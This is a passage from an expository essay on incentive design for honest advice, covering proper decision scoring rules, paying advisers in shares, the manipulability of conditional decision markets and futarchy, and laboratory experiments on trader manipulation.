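Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest two ways to proceed if the company has no signal of its own. It can offer one adviser a share of the profit, which gives that adviser a reason to pass on an honest signal, and ask the others to forecast that signal. Or it can take signals from two advisers and pay them for agreeing with each other, a method known as peer prediction. The two could agree by always giving the same answer, so the company also uses their answers on earlier, similar tasks to penalize blind agreement. In both versions, the company has to prevent collusion,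 because an adviser who supplies a signal could tell the forecasters what to say.

The 2023 simulations tested only the version in which the company has its own signal. Three artificial advisers and an artificial principal learned by trial and error to choose between two projects. After about five million rounds, the forecasting error had levelled off, and the principal picked successful projects as often as a statistical benchmark with access to every signal. The signals fitted the model's assumptions exactly, and Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with human subjects to future work. Their earlier paper, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), used similar learning agents to study markets that choose by lottery and markets with a fixed rule that the agents could manipulate.

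Outside a simulation, the hard part is finding a proxy that is verifiable and correlated with how well the action would turn out. The energy company could measure sunlight at one site and wind speed at the other, whichever project it builds. The broadcaster with one free slot could try both shows on a test audience. But advisers earn nothing for knowledge that the proxy doesn't reflect. If pay depends on wind speeds, an adviser who knows that the turbine supplier is about to go bankrupt has no reason to mention it.

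The proxy can also reward the wrong knowledge. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the signals are related only through the quality of the projects. If the adviser and the company's engineer have both read the same consultant's report, the adviser can earn more by predicting the engineer's mistakes as well as the engineer's sound judgements. For some decisions, such as whether to replace a chief executive, it is hard to think of a proxy that the company could measure whichever option it chose and that would provide much information about both.

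## What can a principal learn by giving the adviser a share in the result?

A company that only wants to build the best project can give the adviser a percentage of the profit, as Chen and colleagues suggest, and follow the recommendation, without using a lottery or a proxy. But the company then doesn't learn how good the recommended project is, which it may need to know to arrange a loan or decide how many people to hire. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the company can generally learn only one more number, the project's expected utility, without giving the adviser a reason to recommend a worse project.

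In this model, the adviser names one project and forecasts its outcome. The company builds that project and pays the adviser by a formula that depends only on the forecast and the actual outcome. Unlike a promise to choose by lottery, the company's promise to follow the recommendation is easy to believe, because an honest adviser recommends the project that the company would choose with the same information.

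Oesterheld and Conitzer call the formula proper if, whatever the adviser believes, no report pays more on average than recommending the best project and forecasting it honestly. The simplest useful example is a share, which pays the adviser $1 for each unit of utility the company obtains. An adviser who holds a share wants the company to do as well as possible, but the forecast itself does not affect the payment.

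### Why a bonus for accuracy goes wrong

The company could try to get a good forecast by paying for accuracy as well. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example from the first section shows the difficulty. Under the Brier score, a best project with m equally likely outcomes earns an honest adviser

2/m − m × (1/m)² = 1/m.

A project that is certain to go badly earns 1. With ten possible outcomes, the best project earns only 0.1.

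Adding shares to the Brier score can lead the adviser to recommend the best project, but no fixed number of shares is enough for every pair of projects. Suppose the best project's ten outcomes are worth 0.5 to the company on average, and the bad project is worth 0. With one share, the adviser expects 0.6 from the best project and 1 from the bad one. With two shares, the adviser expects 1.1 and 1, and so recommends the best project. But a perfectly predictable project worth 0.4 would pay the adviser 1.8 with two shares, and the company would have to give the adviser more than nine shares to make the best project pay more. If the predictable project were worth 0.49, it would take more than ninety.

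### What no payment formula can reveal

Other ways of rewarding accuracy have the same problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main theorem is that a proper formula can strictly reward the adviser for recommending the best project and correctly reporting its expected utility, but not for getting anything else about the project right. For example, the company can't give the adviser a strict incentive to accurately report the variance or the chance of a particular disaster.

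Suppose a project can bring a loss, a modest profit or a large profit, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the company. A steady project is certain to bring the modest profit, while a gamble is equally likely to bring a loss or a large profit. Both have an expected utility of 1.

The first step shows that an honest adviser must expect the same pay from both projects. Suppose the steady project paid the adviser more. If the gamble's chance of a large profit then rose from 50 to 50.001 per cent, the gamble would be the better project. But the expected pay for honesty follows a convex curve, so it can't jump. The adviser would still expect to earn more from the steady project and would recommend it. If the gamble paid the adviser more, the adviser would likewise recommend it even if its chances became slightly worse.

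Let V be this common level of pay. In the second step, an adviser believes that the project is the gamble but reports a 25 per cent chance of a loss, a 50 per cent chance of a modest profit and a 25 per cent chance of a large one. This blurred forecast also has an expected utility of 1, so an adviser who believed it would expect to be paid V. It is also the correct forecast when a fair coin toss decides between the steady project and the gamble, so V is the average of the adviser's expected pay for reporting it on the steady project and on the gamble. Neither amount can exceed V, or an adviser who knew which project it was would gain by lying. Both must therefore equal V, so the adviser loses nothing by reporting the blurred forecast when the project is the gamble.

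The theorem has some minor exceptions. If the adviser calls a loss impossible and a loss occurs, the company can impose a heavy fine without affecting honest advisers. But an adviser who wants to mislead the company can avoid the fine by giving every outcome at least a small probability.

As noted earlier, Chen and Kash's rule for several outcomes pays the same for a safe project as for a gamble with the same expected utility. The theorem shows that no other rule can avoid this.

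It also limits the form of the payment. The blurred forecast earns V on the steady project, where the outcome is always worth 1, and an average of V on the gamble, where it is worth 0 or 2. The payment after a modest profit must therefore be exactly halfway between the other two. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for any given report, the payments must always lie on a straight line like this:

payment = (number of shares) × (utility obtained) − (price).

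The report can change the number of shares and the price, but the number of shares can't be negative, because the adviser would then gain when the company did badly.

Many ordinary pay packages fail this test. Suppose an adviser receives a percentage of any profit above $1 million, as with a stock option. A project that is certain to earn $1 million pays the adviser nothing. A project with a 40 per cent chance of earning $2 million, and otherwise nothing, earns only $800,000 on average but gives the adviser a 40 per cent chance of a bonus. A capped bonus, by contrast, makes the adviser favour safe projects too strongly.

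### Selling shares at a rising price

The formula can naturally be interpreted as the company selling shares to the adviser, with each share costing more than the last. The adviser buys shares until the next one would cost more than it is worth, so the company can infer the adviser's estimate of a share's value from the number bought. Since a share pays the company's utility, its expected value is the expected utility of the recommended project. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to such a sale.

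Othman and Sandholm's rule from 2010 is an example. If p is the reported chance of success, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rule pays

2py − p².

In other words, the adviser buys 2p shares for a total price of p². The company sells the shares in tiny fractions. An adviser who already holds q shares pays q/2 per share for the next fraction, so the price per share rises from zero to p as the adviser's holding grows to 2p shares.

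Suppose the adviser recommends solar and believes it has a 0.6 chance of success. Each share is then worth 0.6.

| Reported chance of success | Shares bought | Total price | Expected value of the shares | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

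The adviser does best by buying 1.2 shares, which bring a net gain of 0.84 if solar succeeds and a loss of 0.36 if it fails. An adviser who stops at 1.0 turns down shares priced below 0.6, and one who buys 1.4 pays more than 0.6 a share for the last 0.2. If the adviser instead recommends wind, which has a 0.4 chance of success, the price list stays the same but each share is worth only 0.4, so the adviser can expect to gain at most 0.16.

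The price of a share must not depend on which project the adviser recommends. If shares in wind were cheaper, the adviser might recommend wind just to get the lower price.

The price must also rise with the number of shares bought. Othman and Sandholm seem to have left this condition out of their general description of these rules, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out. For example, the formula (2 − 2p)y + p² meets the conditions they did list, but its price falls as the adviser buys more shares. An adviser who believes the chance of success is 0.6 expects 0.84 from reporting honestly, 1 from reporting certain success and 1.2 from reporting certain failure. Honesty is the worst choice, because an adviser facing falling prices should buy either as many shares as possible or none.

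Thinking in shares also explains why Chen and Kash's rule fails when utilities can be negative. An adviser who reports an expected utility of −0.8 under that rule ends up with −1.6 shares, a short position that pays off when the company does badly.

Within these limits, the company can design the price list to suit its needs. If it gives the adviser a free share at the start, the adviser has more to lose from a bad recommendation. (An earlier section considered this larger bonus for projects that are all unlikely to succeed.) If it offers one free share and a second for 0.5, it learns only whether the adviser values a share at more than 0.5, which may be all the bank wants to know. If it needs a precise answer around 0.6, it can sell more shares at prices near that value. An error of 0.1 costs the adviser 0.01 in the table, but would cost 0.1 if the company sold ten times as many shares at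 prices between 0.5 and 0.7. A later section covers how many shares to offer when the adviser has to do expensive research, and what happens when several advisers hold shares.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also let the company have private information. Suppose the company's engineers will test the solar site before it builds. The adviser can recommend solar if the test goes well and wind if it doesn't, and can buy separate shares for each result that pay only if that result occurs. If the adviser thinks the test has a 0.3 chance of going well, and that solar would then have an expected utility of 0.6, a share for that result is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The recommendation can't influence the test, so the company can also pay an ordinary Brier score for a forecast of the test result. It can then divide 0.18 by 0.3 to recover the adviser's estimate of 0.6 for solar.

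### Principals who don't maximize expected utility

So far the company has cared only about expected utility. Chen and colleagues had already asked in 2014 which preferences a principal can have and still get an honest recommendation. Their principal ranks distributions over outcomes, so it might care about the spread of the profits as well as the average. They call a payment formula a recommendation rule if an adviser who wants the highest expected payment always recommends an action that the principal would most prefer if it shared the adviser's beliefs.

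Such a rule exists exactly when some convex function G is higher for one distribution than for another whenever the principal strictly prefers the first. (G must also have a tangent at every point, including the edges.) The principal can then calculate the payments by putting G into Gneiting and Raftery's formula. An honest adviser expects to earn G of the recommended action's distribution, and so recommends the action with the highest G. Convexity is also necessary, because an honest adviser's expected pay is convex under any formula.

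A parent with one concert ticket and two children might strictly prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child. A principal with this kind of preference has no such convex function G, because the coin toss is a mixture of the two choices and a convex function can't be higher at a mixture than at both of its parts. For any principal who has a convex G, some single action is always at least as good as every lottery, so the adviser only needs to name one action.

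If G is strictly convex, the same payment also gives the adviser a strict incentive to forecast every detail of the recommended action's outcome. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, because a principal who maximizes expected utility doesn't have a strictly convex G when there are three or more outcomes. The steady project, the gamble and every mixture of the two have the same expected utility. The theorem's first step shows that the adviser's expected payment must be the same for all of them, so G is flat along the line between them. This problem doesn't arise with only two outcomes, because the chance of success is then the whole forecast.

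A strictly convex G suits a principal with more unusual preferences. The Brier score comes from one such G, the sum of the squared probabilities, which is highest when one outcome is certain. It is therefore the right payment for a principal who wants predictability and doesn't care what the outcome is. In the example with m outcomes, this principal would want the project that is certain to fail.

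### When the company knows that its options are far apart

The theorem still leaves one way to learn more. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that their proof relies on the adviser's reward being a single number. If the adviser also received a second kind of reward, and cared about it only to break ties in the first, the company could base the second reward on accuracy. Such advisers are hard to find, but a small enough payment for accuracy can have the same effect if the company knows that the best option will be clearly better than the others.

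Boeken and colleagues turned this into a theorem. The adviser forecasts the outcome of every action, the principal takes the action with the highest expected utility according to those forecasts, and the adviser receives

utility obtained + Δ × accuracy score.

The accuracy score can be any strictly proper scoring rule, and both it and utility are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The principal must know in advance that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than a positive number Δ. An adviser who steers the principal to a worse action then loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy. The adviser therefore wants the principal to take the best action, and a fully honest forecast for that action, including the variance and the chance of disaster, pays more than any other.

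Boeken and colleagues also assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action chosen. The assumption would fail if, for instance, a gloomy forecast discouraged the staff who had to build the project.

In the earlier example, the best project had ten equally likely outcomes worth 0.5 on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, its honest Brier score is 0.55, and that of a perfectly predictable project is 1. Suppose the company knows that any two projects differ in average worth by more than 0.2 and sets Δ at 0.2. The best project then pays the adviser 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.61, while a predictable project worth less than 0.3 pays less than 0.5. But if the company is wrong and a predictable project is worth 0.45, that project pays 0.65, and the adviser will steer the company towards it.

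Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they cover different sets of beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer require honesty to be a best choice whatever the adviser believes, and the first step of their proof compares the steady project with a gamble that is very slightly better or worse. Boeken and colleagues rule out such comparisons. If the company can never face a choice between two nearly equal projects, it doesn't matter that the more predictable one would pay the adviser more.

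The assumption about the gap is strong. The company has to know, before it hears from the adviser, that no two of its options are close in utility, although it hired the adviser to find out how good they are. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a gap of more than 0.2, it can consider at most five projects. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a gap may be plausible when the choice is whether to take a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. But some risky operations are only slightly better or worse than not operating, and those are the cases where a surgeon most needs advice.

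The payment may still be useful when the company isn't sure of the gap. The accuracy bonus cannot exceed Δ, so an adviser will not steer the company to a project more than Δ worse than the best one. In the example, the company lost 0.05 because the adviser was dishonest. A company could decide that a full forecast of the project it builds is worth risking a loss of that size.

The company could make Δ very small to limit the loss, but this weakens the incentive to be accurate. With Δ at 0.01, the difference between a perfect forecast and the worst possible one is worth as much to the adviser as a hundredth of a unit of utility. The company can restore the incentive by multiplying the whole payment by 100, but it must then hand out 100 shares instead of one. The previous section described the same problem with lotteries, where a smaller chance of building the worse project required larger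 payments.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that a share in the result, even without the accuracy score, makes the adviser want the best result for the company, because the adviser's pay depends on it. This holds however the company makes its decision, even if office politics plays a part. They let utility depend on the action as well as the outcome, so the company can deduct the extra cost of building solar before it pays the adviser. But the share does not guarantee honesty. If the board will choose solar only when the forecast puts it far ahead of wind, the adviser may exaggerate solar's chances for the company's own good.

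### Does the company have to know what it wants?

All these payments depend on the principal's utility, so someone has to put a number on the result. Profit may be close enough for an energy company, but finding a number is much harder for a hospital, or for a government deciding on a new school curriculum. This difficulty is the main objection to paying in shares, and it is part of the reason *Joint Scoring Rules* looks for a way to pay for accuracy alone. The objection is especially strong for AI systems, because if developers could write down everything they wanted in a formula, they could train a system to maximize it and would have less need for an honest adviser.

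But paying in shares doesn't require such a formula. The principal only has to judge one outcome, after it has occurred. Patients choosing between two operations would struggle to say in advance how they value every combination of pain, mobility and risk. A year later, they can probably rate how well things turned out from 0 to 10, and the surgeon's pay can depend on that rating. The surgeon then has to work out what the patient will value.

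The principal can also make the decision itself. It can ask for a forecast of every option, choose the option it likes best, calculate that option's expected utility from the forecast, and sell the adviser shares at the matching price. This requires it to value outcomes that may never happen, but a principal who pays only for accuracy also has to do this to compare the forecasts and choose. For a serious decision, the forecasts may cover an enormous number of possible outcomes, and judging them all is much harder than judging the single one that occurs.

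The company can even benefit if the adviser is unsure what it wants. The adviser could pass off the gamble as a mixture of a loss, a modest profit and a large profit without losing anything, because the company valued the modest profit at exactly 1, halfway between the other two. If the company valued it at 1.5 instead, the blurred forecast would have an expected utility of 1.25, although the gamble would still be worth only 1. Under Chen and Kash's rule, the adviser would then buy too many shares and lose 0.0625 on average. An adviser who thinks this might happen therefore has a reason to get the details right, including those of any project that the company might turn out to prefer. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the company's utilities are fixed and known. The benefit is limited, however, because an adviser to an energy company can usually guess that it wants to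 make money.

This reply deals with the difficulty of specifying utility in advance, but the principal still has to measure it afterwards, and the adviser is paid according to that measurement even if it is wrong. Suppose the company pays the adviser a share of the first year's profit, and one type of turbine is cheap but tends to break down in the fifth year. The adviser will recommend that turbine and forecast the first year's profit accurately. An adviser paid only for accuracy would have no reason to favour it, although a company that looked only at forecasts of first-year profit would still choose it. The company could wait five years before paying, if the adviser agrees. Waiting doesn't help a principal who can't recognize a bad result even after seeing it, or whose adviser also writes the report on how the project went.

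## Do decision markets give traders the right incentives?

So far the company has had one adviser who knows about both projects, but often the knowledge is more scattered. An engineer knows the solar site, a banker knows what wind farms have been earning, and the company may not know whom to ask. Hanson's decision markets let anyone who thinks they know something bet on it. But in the form Hanson proposed, a trader can make money by leading the company to the worse project, and Othman and Sandholm proved that a better scoring rule can't fix this.

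### One market for each option

The company opens a solar market and a wind market. In each, people trade claims that pay $1 if that project makes a profit. When the markets close, the company builds the project with the higher price. If it builds solar, it settles the solar claims once the outcome is known, cancels all the wind trades and refunds the traders. A trader who buys a wind claim for 40 cents risks the money only if the company builds wind, so the claim is worth buying if wind would have more than a 40% chance of profit once built.

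The same method works for any choice with a measurable result. In one of Hanson's early examples, people bet in two markets on whether the United States will go to war. Bets in one market are called off if Clinton is not elected president, and bets in the other are called off if Clinton is elected. The difference between the two prices is the traders' estimate of how the election result would affect the risk of war.

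Markets like these may attract few traders, and someone who knows about wind turbines may find nobody to bet against. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solves this problem with a market scoring rule. The market always has a current forecast, which anyone may change. A trader who changes it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one:

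payment = S(new forecast, outcome) − S(old forecast, outcome).

Suppose the solar market opens at 0.5, one trader raises it to 0.6 and a second then raises it to 0.7. Under the Brier score, the first trader receives 0.18 if solar makes a profit and pays 0.22 if it makes a loss. The second receives 0.14 or pays 0.26. The old forecast is fixed by the time a trader arrives, so in an ordinary prediction market the trader does best by moving the forecast to their own belief. A trader who agrees with the current forecast can't expect to earn anything.

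The payments in between cancel out, so the company's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. With the logarithmic rule, the company can lose at most 0.69 times a constant it chooses on a yes/no market that opens at 0.5. The rule also works as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell claims at a price that moves with each trade. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that it behaves like an ordinary scoring rule if only one person trades.

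### Profiting from the worse project

Chen and colleagues show that when the company cancels one of the markets, a trader can expect no payment for correcting a forecast. In their example, the forecasts stand at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader to arrive agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If this trader lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, wind becomes the favourite and the company builds it. The solar market is then void, and the trader's expected payment is zero because the trader hasn't improved the wind forecast.

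The trader can do better by also claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then builds solar and pays for the corrected solar forecast. Under the Brier score the expected payment is twice the square of the correction,

2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9.

The lie about wind costs nothing, because the company cancels that market, but it lowers the company's chance of profit from 0.4 to 0.33.

This manipulation works only for the last trader. A later trader who knew the truth could raise wind from zero back to 2/5, get the company to build it, and expect to earn 0.32. Othman and Sandholm found one that informed later traders have no reason to undo. Prices stand at 0.8 for solar and 0.2 for wind, and the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If an honest trader raised wind to 0.75, solar would still have the higher price, so the trader would earn nothing.

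Now suppose that the company sells shares in each project as in the previous section, and that the price of a share equals the number already sold. A trader who pushes wind just past 0.8 buys 0.6 shares at an average price of 0.5. The company builds wind, each share is worth 0.75, and the trader expects to gain

0.6 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.15.

A later trader who knows the true chances can see that wind is overpriced. But if they lower it to 0.75, the company builds solar and cancels their trade, and they can't earn anything on solar because its price was already right. They might make a tiny profit by lowering wind slightly while keeping it the favourite. The trader in Chen and colleagues' example could have done the same. By lowering solar only to 0.41, just above wind's correct price of 0.4, the trader would still have expected to earn 0.21 and would have left later traders no reward for making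 wind the favourite.

This share scheme pays half of what Othman and Sandholm's rule pays, and that rule keeps a single adviser honest. A single adviser would earn 0.32 on average from solar and 0.28 from wind, so they would recommend solar. In the market, however, the reward for pricing solar has already gone to whoever moved its price to 0.8. The trader can now profit only from the wind market, and only if the company builds wind.

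The same argument works for every strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose solar's price is right and wind is underpriced, though wind's true chance is only slightly lower than solar's. If a trader corrects wind's price honestly, the company still builds solar and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead raises wind's price just past solar's, the company builds wind. The new price is only slightly too high, so the trader earns almost the full reward for correcting it. A company that always builds the favourite therefore can't make honesty every trader's best choice. More than fifteen years after Othman and Sandholm's proof, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls it a hard problem to use such markets for real decisions, and cites this manipulation as an example.

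### How bad can the chosen project be?

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the company loses five percentage points, but the loss can be much larger depending on how the market maker sets its prices.

A trader who pushes wind's price above solar's has to buy all the wind shares on sale between the two prices. This is profitable only if a wind share is worth more than the average price paid. When the market maker sells equal numbers of shares at every price, that average is halfway between wind's old price and solar's price. Since wind's old price can't be below zero, the trader loses money unless wind's true chance of success is more than half of solar's. The company may end up with the worse project, but that project will be at least half as likely to succeed as the better one.

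The logarithmic market maker offers no such guarantee. The lower the price, the more shares it sells for each cent of increase, without limit as the price approaches zero. If wind starts at 0.001 and solar stands at 0.8, a trader who raises wind to solar's price pays an average of about 0.19 per share, and so can profit by getting the company to build a wind project with a 0.2 chance of success. If wind starts at one in a million, a chance of 0.11 is enough. There is therefore no limit to how bad a project traders can profitably promote, even though the logarithmic rule limits how much the company pays them.

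Othman and Sandholm therefore proposed market makers designed to limit manipulation. Such a market maker has to sell most of its shares at high prices, so that the trader pays nearly solar's price for most of them. For example, if the number of shares sold grows with the ninth power of the price, the trader always pays an average of at least 90 per cent of solar's price, and so loses money by promoting any project less than 90 per cent as good as solar. But this market maker sells only 0.2 per cent of its shares at prices below 0.5. Traders would earn almost nothing for discovering that a project has a 0.4 chance of success instead of 0.1, and a company whose projects are all unlikely to succeed would learn very little.

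These guarantees also assume that solar's price stays accurate. As in Chen and colleagues' example, the last trader can push that price down without losing money, and no pricing rule prevents this. The company's only protection is that someone better informed may trade afterwards.

### Markets that choose by lottery

Choosing projects by lottery and dividing payments by the odds, which makes a single adviser honest about every project, also works in a market. In Chen and colleagues' example, the last trader expects 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar, even if this makes wind the favourite. Pushing the forecast for wind down to zero would now cost the trader 0.32. In the other example, the trader expects 0.151 for moving wind to its true chance and 0.150 for pushing it to 0.8, so manipulation no longer earns more than honesty.

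A trader who thinks only about the current trade does best here by being honest. One who can trade twice might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting their mistakes, as can also happen in ordinary prediction markets. Theorists have proved that prices in those markets eventually reflect everything the traders know, even if the traders plan ahead. Chen and colleagues note that this result carries over to a lottery-based decision market if what traders know about solar is independent of wind's prospects. They left open the case where information about solar bears on wind too, such as news of an energy subsidy or a fall in electricity prices.

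Chen and colleagues also left open how to run such a market by trading securities, which many people find more familiar than editing forecasts. The right payment depends on the lottery's odds, which the company doesn't know until trading ends. Wang and Pfeiffer solved this problem in 2021 by making the value of a winning security depend on those odds. If the lottery gave wind a chance of d and the company builds it, each security on the actual outcome pays 1/d dollars instead of $1. Securities on the other project pay nothing, and their buyers get no refund.

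Suppose the company gives wind one chance in ten, and a trader bets that wind will make a profit when the price is 25 cents. The trader's gain or loss depends on which design the company uses:

| What happens | Called-off bet, multiplied by ten | Wang and Pfeiffer's security |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds solar | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Company builds wind, which makes a profit | +$7.50 | +$9.75 |
| Company builds wind, which makes a loss | −$2.50 | −$0.25 |

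A trader who thinks wind has a 0.4 chance of making a profit expects to gain 15 cents from either the called-off bet or the security. With the called-off bet, the company may have to collect $2.50 from someone who staked 25 cents, whereas a trader who buys the security has already paid the most they can lose. Traders who think the price is too high can buy the security that pays if wind makes a loss, so nobody needs to sell a security they don't own. But the security loses money more than 95 per cent of the time, which won't suit a trader who dislikes risk, and the company still has to pay $10 for each security that wins.

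### When honest prices still mislead

Called-off markets have another problem, even if no one lies. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that prices show how well things go when an organisation takes an action, which may differ from how well they go because of it. Futarchy is Hanson's name for governing an organisation or a country by decision markets.

In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers will reveal which kind of coin B is a day before trading ends, then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. If B turns out to be the tails coin, they will flip A and refund everyone who bet on B. Before the announcement, a claim on B is worth almost $1, because it will either win or be refunded.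 Anyone who had to choose a coin at that point and went by the prices would pick B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the calculation but argues that organisations can avoid the problem. It arises only when information that affects the decision comes out after traders have set a price. An organisation can prevent this by announcing in advance when it will decide, basing the decision on the closing prices, and letting people with inside information trade. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can hold a new market at each possible decision time and include waiting as an option.

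That is good advice for a company that lets the market decide. A board that treats prices as one consideration among several will find it harder to follow, because its members may learn something in private after trading ends. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved, to give good estimates of what happens without a change. But if the bets count all rejections equally, traders still have to allow for proposals that the organisation rejected because of late news.

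Dividing by the odds removes this bias as well. Suppose the organisers promise to flip B with a chance of 0.99 if it is the heads coin and 0.01 if it is the tails coin, and use Wang and Pfeiffer's securities. A security on heads for coin B is then worth

0.59 × 0.99 × (1 ÷ 0.99) = 0.59

before the announcement, which is exactly B's chance of landing heads. As with any such lottery, the organisers have to know the exact odds, which here depend on what they learned about the coin.

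### Several advisers who hold shares

A company that refuses to choose by lottery can still consult several people, but it can't let them trade freely. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their theorem about shares to this case. They assume that the advisers start with the same beliefs, that each then receives private evidence, and that the company always takes the best action given all their reports. They ask which payments make honesty each adviser's best choice when the others are honest.

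In one scheme that works, each adviser submits their evidence and a plan. For every piece of evidence the others might have, the plan lists what to recommend and what a share would then be worth. The company looks up the entry in each plan that matches the others' evidence, settles disagreements by majority vote, and sells each adviser shares at a rising price. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when the others' evidence leaves open every possibility about the projects, any scheme that works must pay each adviser essentially this way.

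Therefore, no adviser may profit if the project fails. In an ordinary stock market, someone who expects a company to do badly can short its shares by selling borrowed ones and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. An adviser with a short position who knows that the turbines are faulty would want the company to buy them. Wang and Pfeiffer's traders can bet on a loss without causing this problem, because the lottery and the matching payouts leave them nothing to gain from influencing the decision.

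Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the company can't pay advisers according to how much their reports change its decision. Suppose everyone expects the company to build solar, with a 0.6 chance of success. An engineer might investigate and find nothing new, or might find that the solar site floods, which cuts solar's chance to 0.1, and that a better turbine raises wind's chance to 0.6. The second report prevents a bad mistake, but a share in the best project is worth 0.6 in both cases. If the engineer also learns the same things about the other advisers' evidence from either finding, the expected pay must be the same for both, whereas a prediction market would pay nothing for the first report and a lot for the second.

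According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the company can do no better than to set the pay before it hears the evidence. It can offer more shares to people whose information is likely to be valuable, and none to people whose information can't affect the decision. It has more freedom if one adviser knows for certain that solar is best and says so. It can then safely pay a second adviser a Brier score for forecasting how solar will turn out, because the second adviser can no longer influence the choice.

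If the company opened a single market in shares that pay its realised profit, whichever project it builds, it would never have to cancel a trade. But if the traders deal only with one another, whatever one gains another loses, so when someone offers to sell a share for 0.6, a careful buyer will wonder what the seller knows. Economists have shown that rational traders who start from the same beliefs, and have no other reason to trade, should turn down every such offer. Hanson makes the related point that taking part in most betting markets seems irrational, which is one reason to subsidize them through a market scoring rule. Here the company would have to provide the subsidy by selling the shares itself and forbid short-selling. Even then, it would learn from the price only how well it was likely to do, and would still have to ask the shareholders which project to build.

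## How have decision markets performed in experiments and in use?

Othman and Sandholm proved that a trader can profit by misleading a company that always builds the option the market favours, but real traders first have to notice the opportunity. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether traders notice it, using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

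In one experiment, a computer acted as the principal and had to choose one of two urns, with the goal of drawing a black ball. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Before the computer chose, participants who knew how many black balls each urn held traded in two markets, one for each urn. The experimenters made the opportunity to manipulate easy to notice. They turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected profit in each market. Manipulation paid on average five times as much as honest trading.

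In the first experiment, 398 people traded for eight rounds, each alone with an automated market maker. The results depended on how the computer chose:

| How the computer chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | n/a |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Took the urn with the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
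| Held a lottery that favoured the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |

Some people did manipulate prices. In rounds where people could profit by lying, the combined pricing error in the two markets was almost six percentage points higher under the two rules that used prices than when the computer drew from both urns. There was no such difference in the other rounds. But the worse urn often had the higher price even when nobody had a reason to lie, and manipulation made this only about four percentage points more frequent.

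Teschner and colleagues conclude that a principal should follow the prices, since the lottery led to many more bad choices and no less manipulation. That conclusion is fair for a principal who usually follows the market, but the experiment didn't test Chen and colleagues' scheme. The experimenters describe ordinary payments for the chosen urn, not divided by the probability of choosing it, and a lottery without that adjustment doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

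In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, so that either could undo the other's manipulation. Pricing errors were no higher when the computer followed the prices than when it tossed a coin, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The evidence for this is limited, because their estimate that following the prices reduced the error by 0.6 points has a standard error of 5 points. An increase as large as the one in the first experiment is still quite possible.

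People may also learn to manipulate the market when they have more time and more to gain. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a site for trading on political outcomes that awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed time. In its first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline. The site responded by closing the market at a random, unannounced time.

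### Testing the lottery with the right payments

ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, divided the payments by the odds. Her 96 participants at the University of Auckland traded in groups of four on whether each of two urns was mostly red or mostly blue. Two traders each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one ball from the second. To price an urn correctly, the market had to combine what its two traders had seen.

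One set of groups received payment for both urns. A second set followed a fixed rule, under which only the urn with the higher price for red paid out. In a third set, a lottery chose that urn with a 75 per cent chance and the other with a 25 per cent chance, and a winning claim paid $1.33 on the first or $4 on the second. ElKashef compared the final prices with the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would calculate from the balls. The average error was 0.198 when both urns paid, 0.252 under the fixed rule and 0.224 under the lottery. The fixed rule did significantly worse than paying for both urns, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the lottery.

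The errors under the fixed rule were largest where the theory predicts. If both traders had seen a blue ball, the urn had only a 6 per cent chance of being mostly red, but the price for red ended at around 40 per cent. Participants seem to have avoided betting on blue. A bet on blue lowered the urn's price for red, which made the computer less likely to choose that urn. Unlike in Hanson's design, traders got no refund for bets on the urn that was not chosen.

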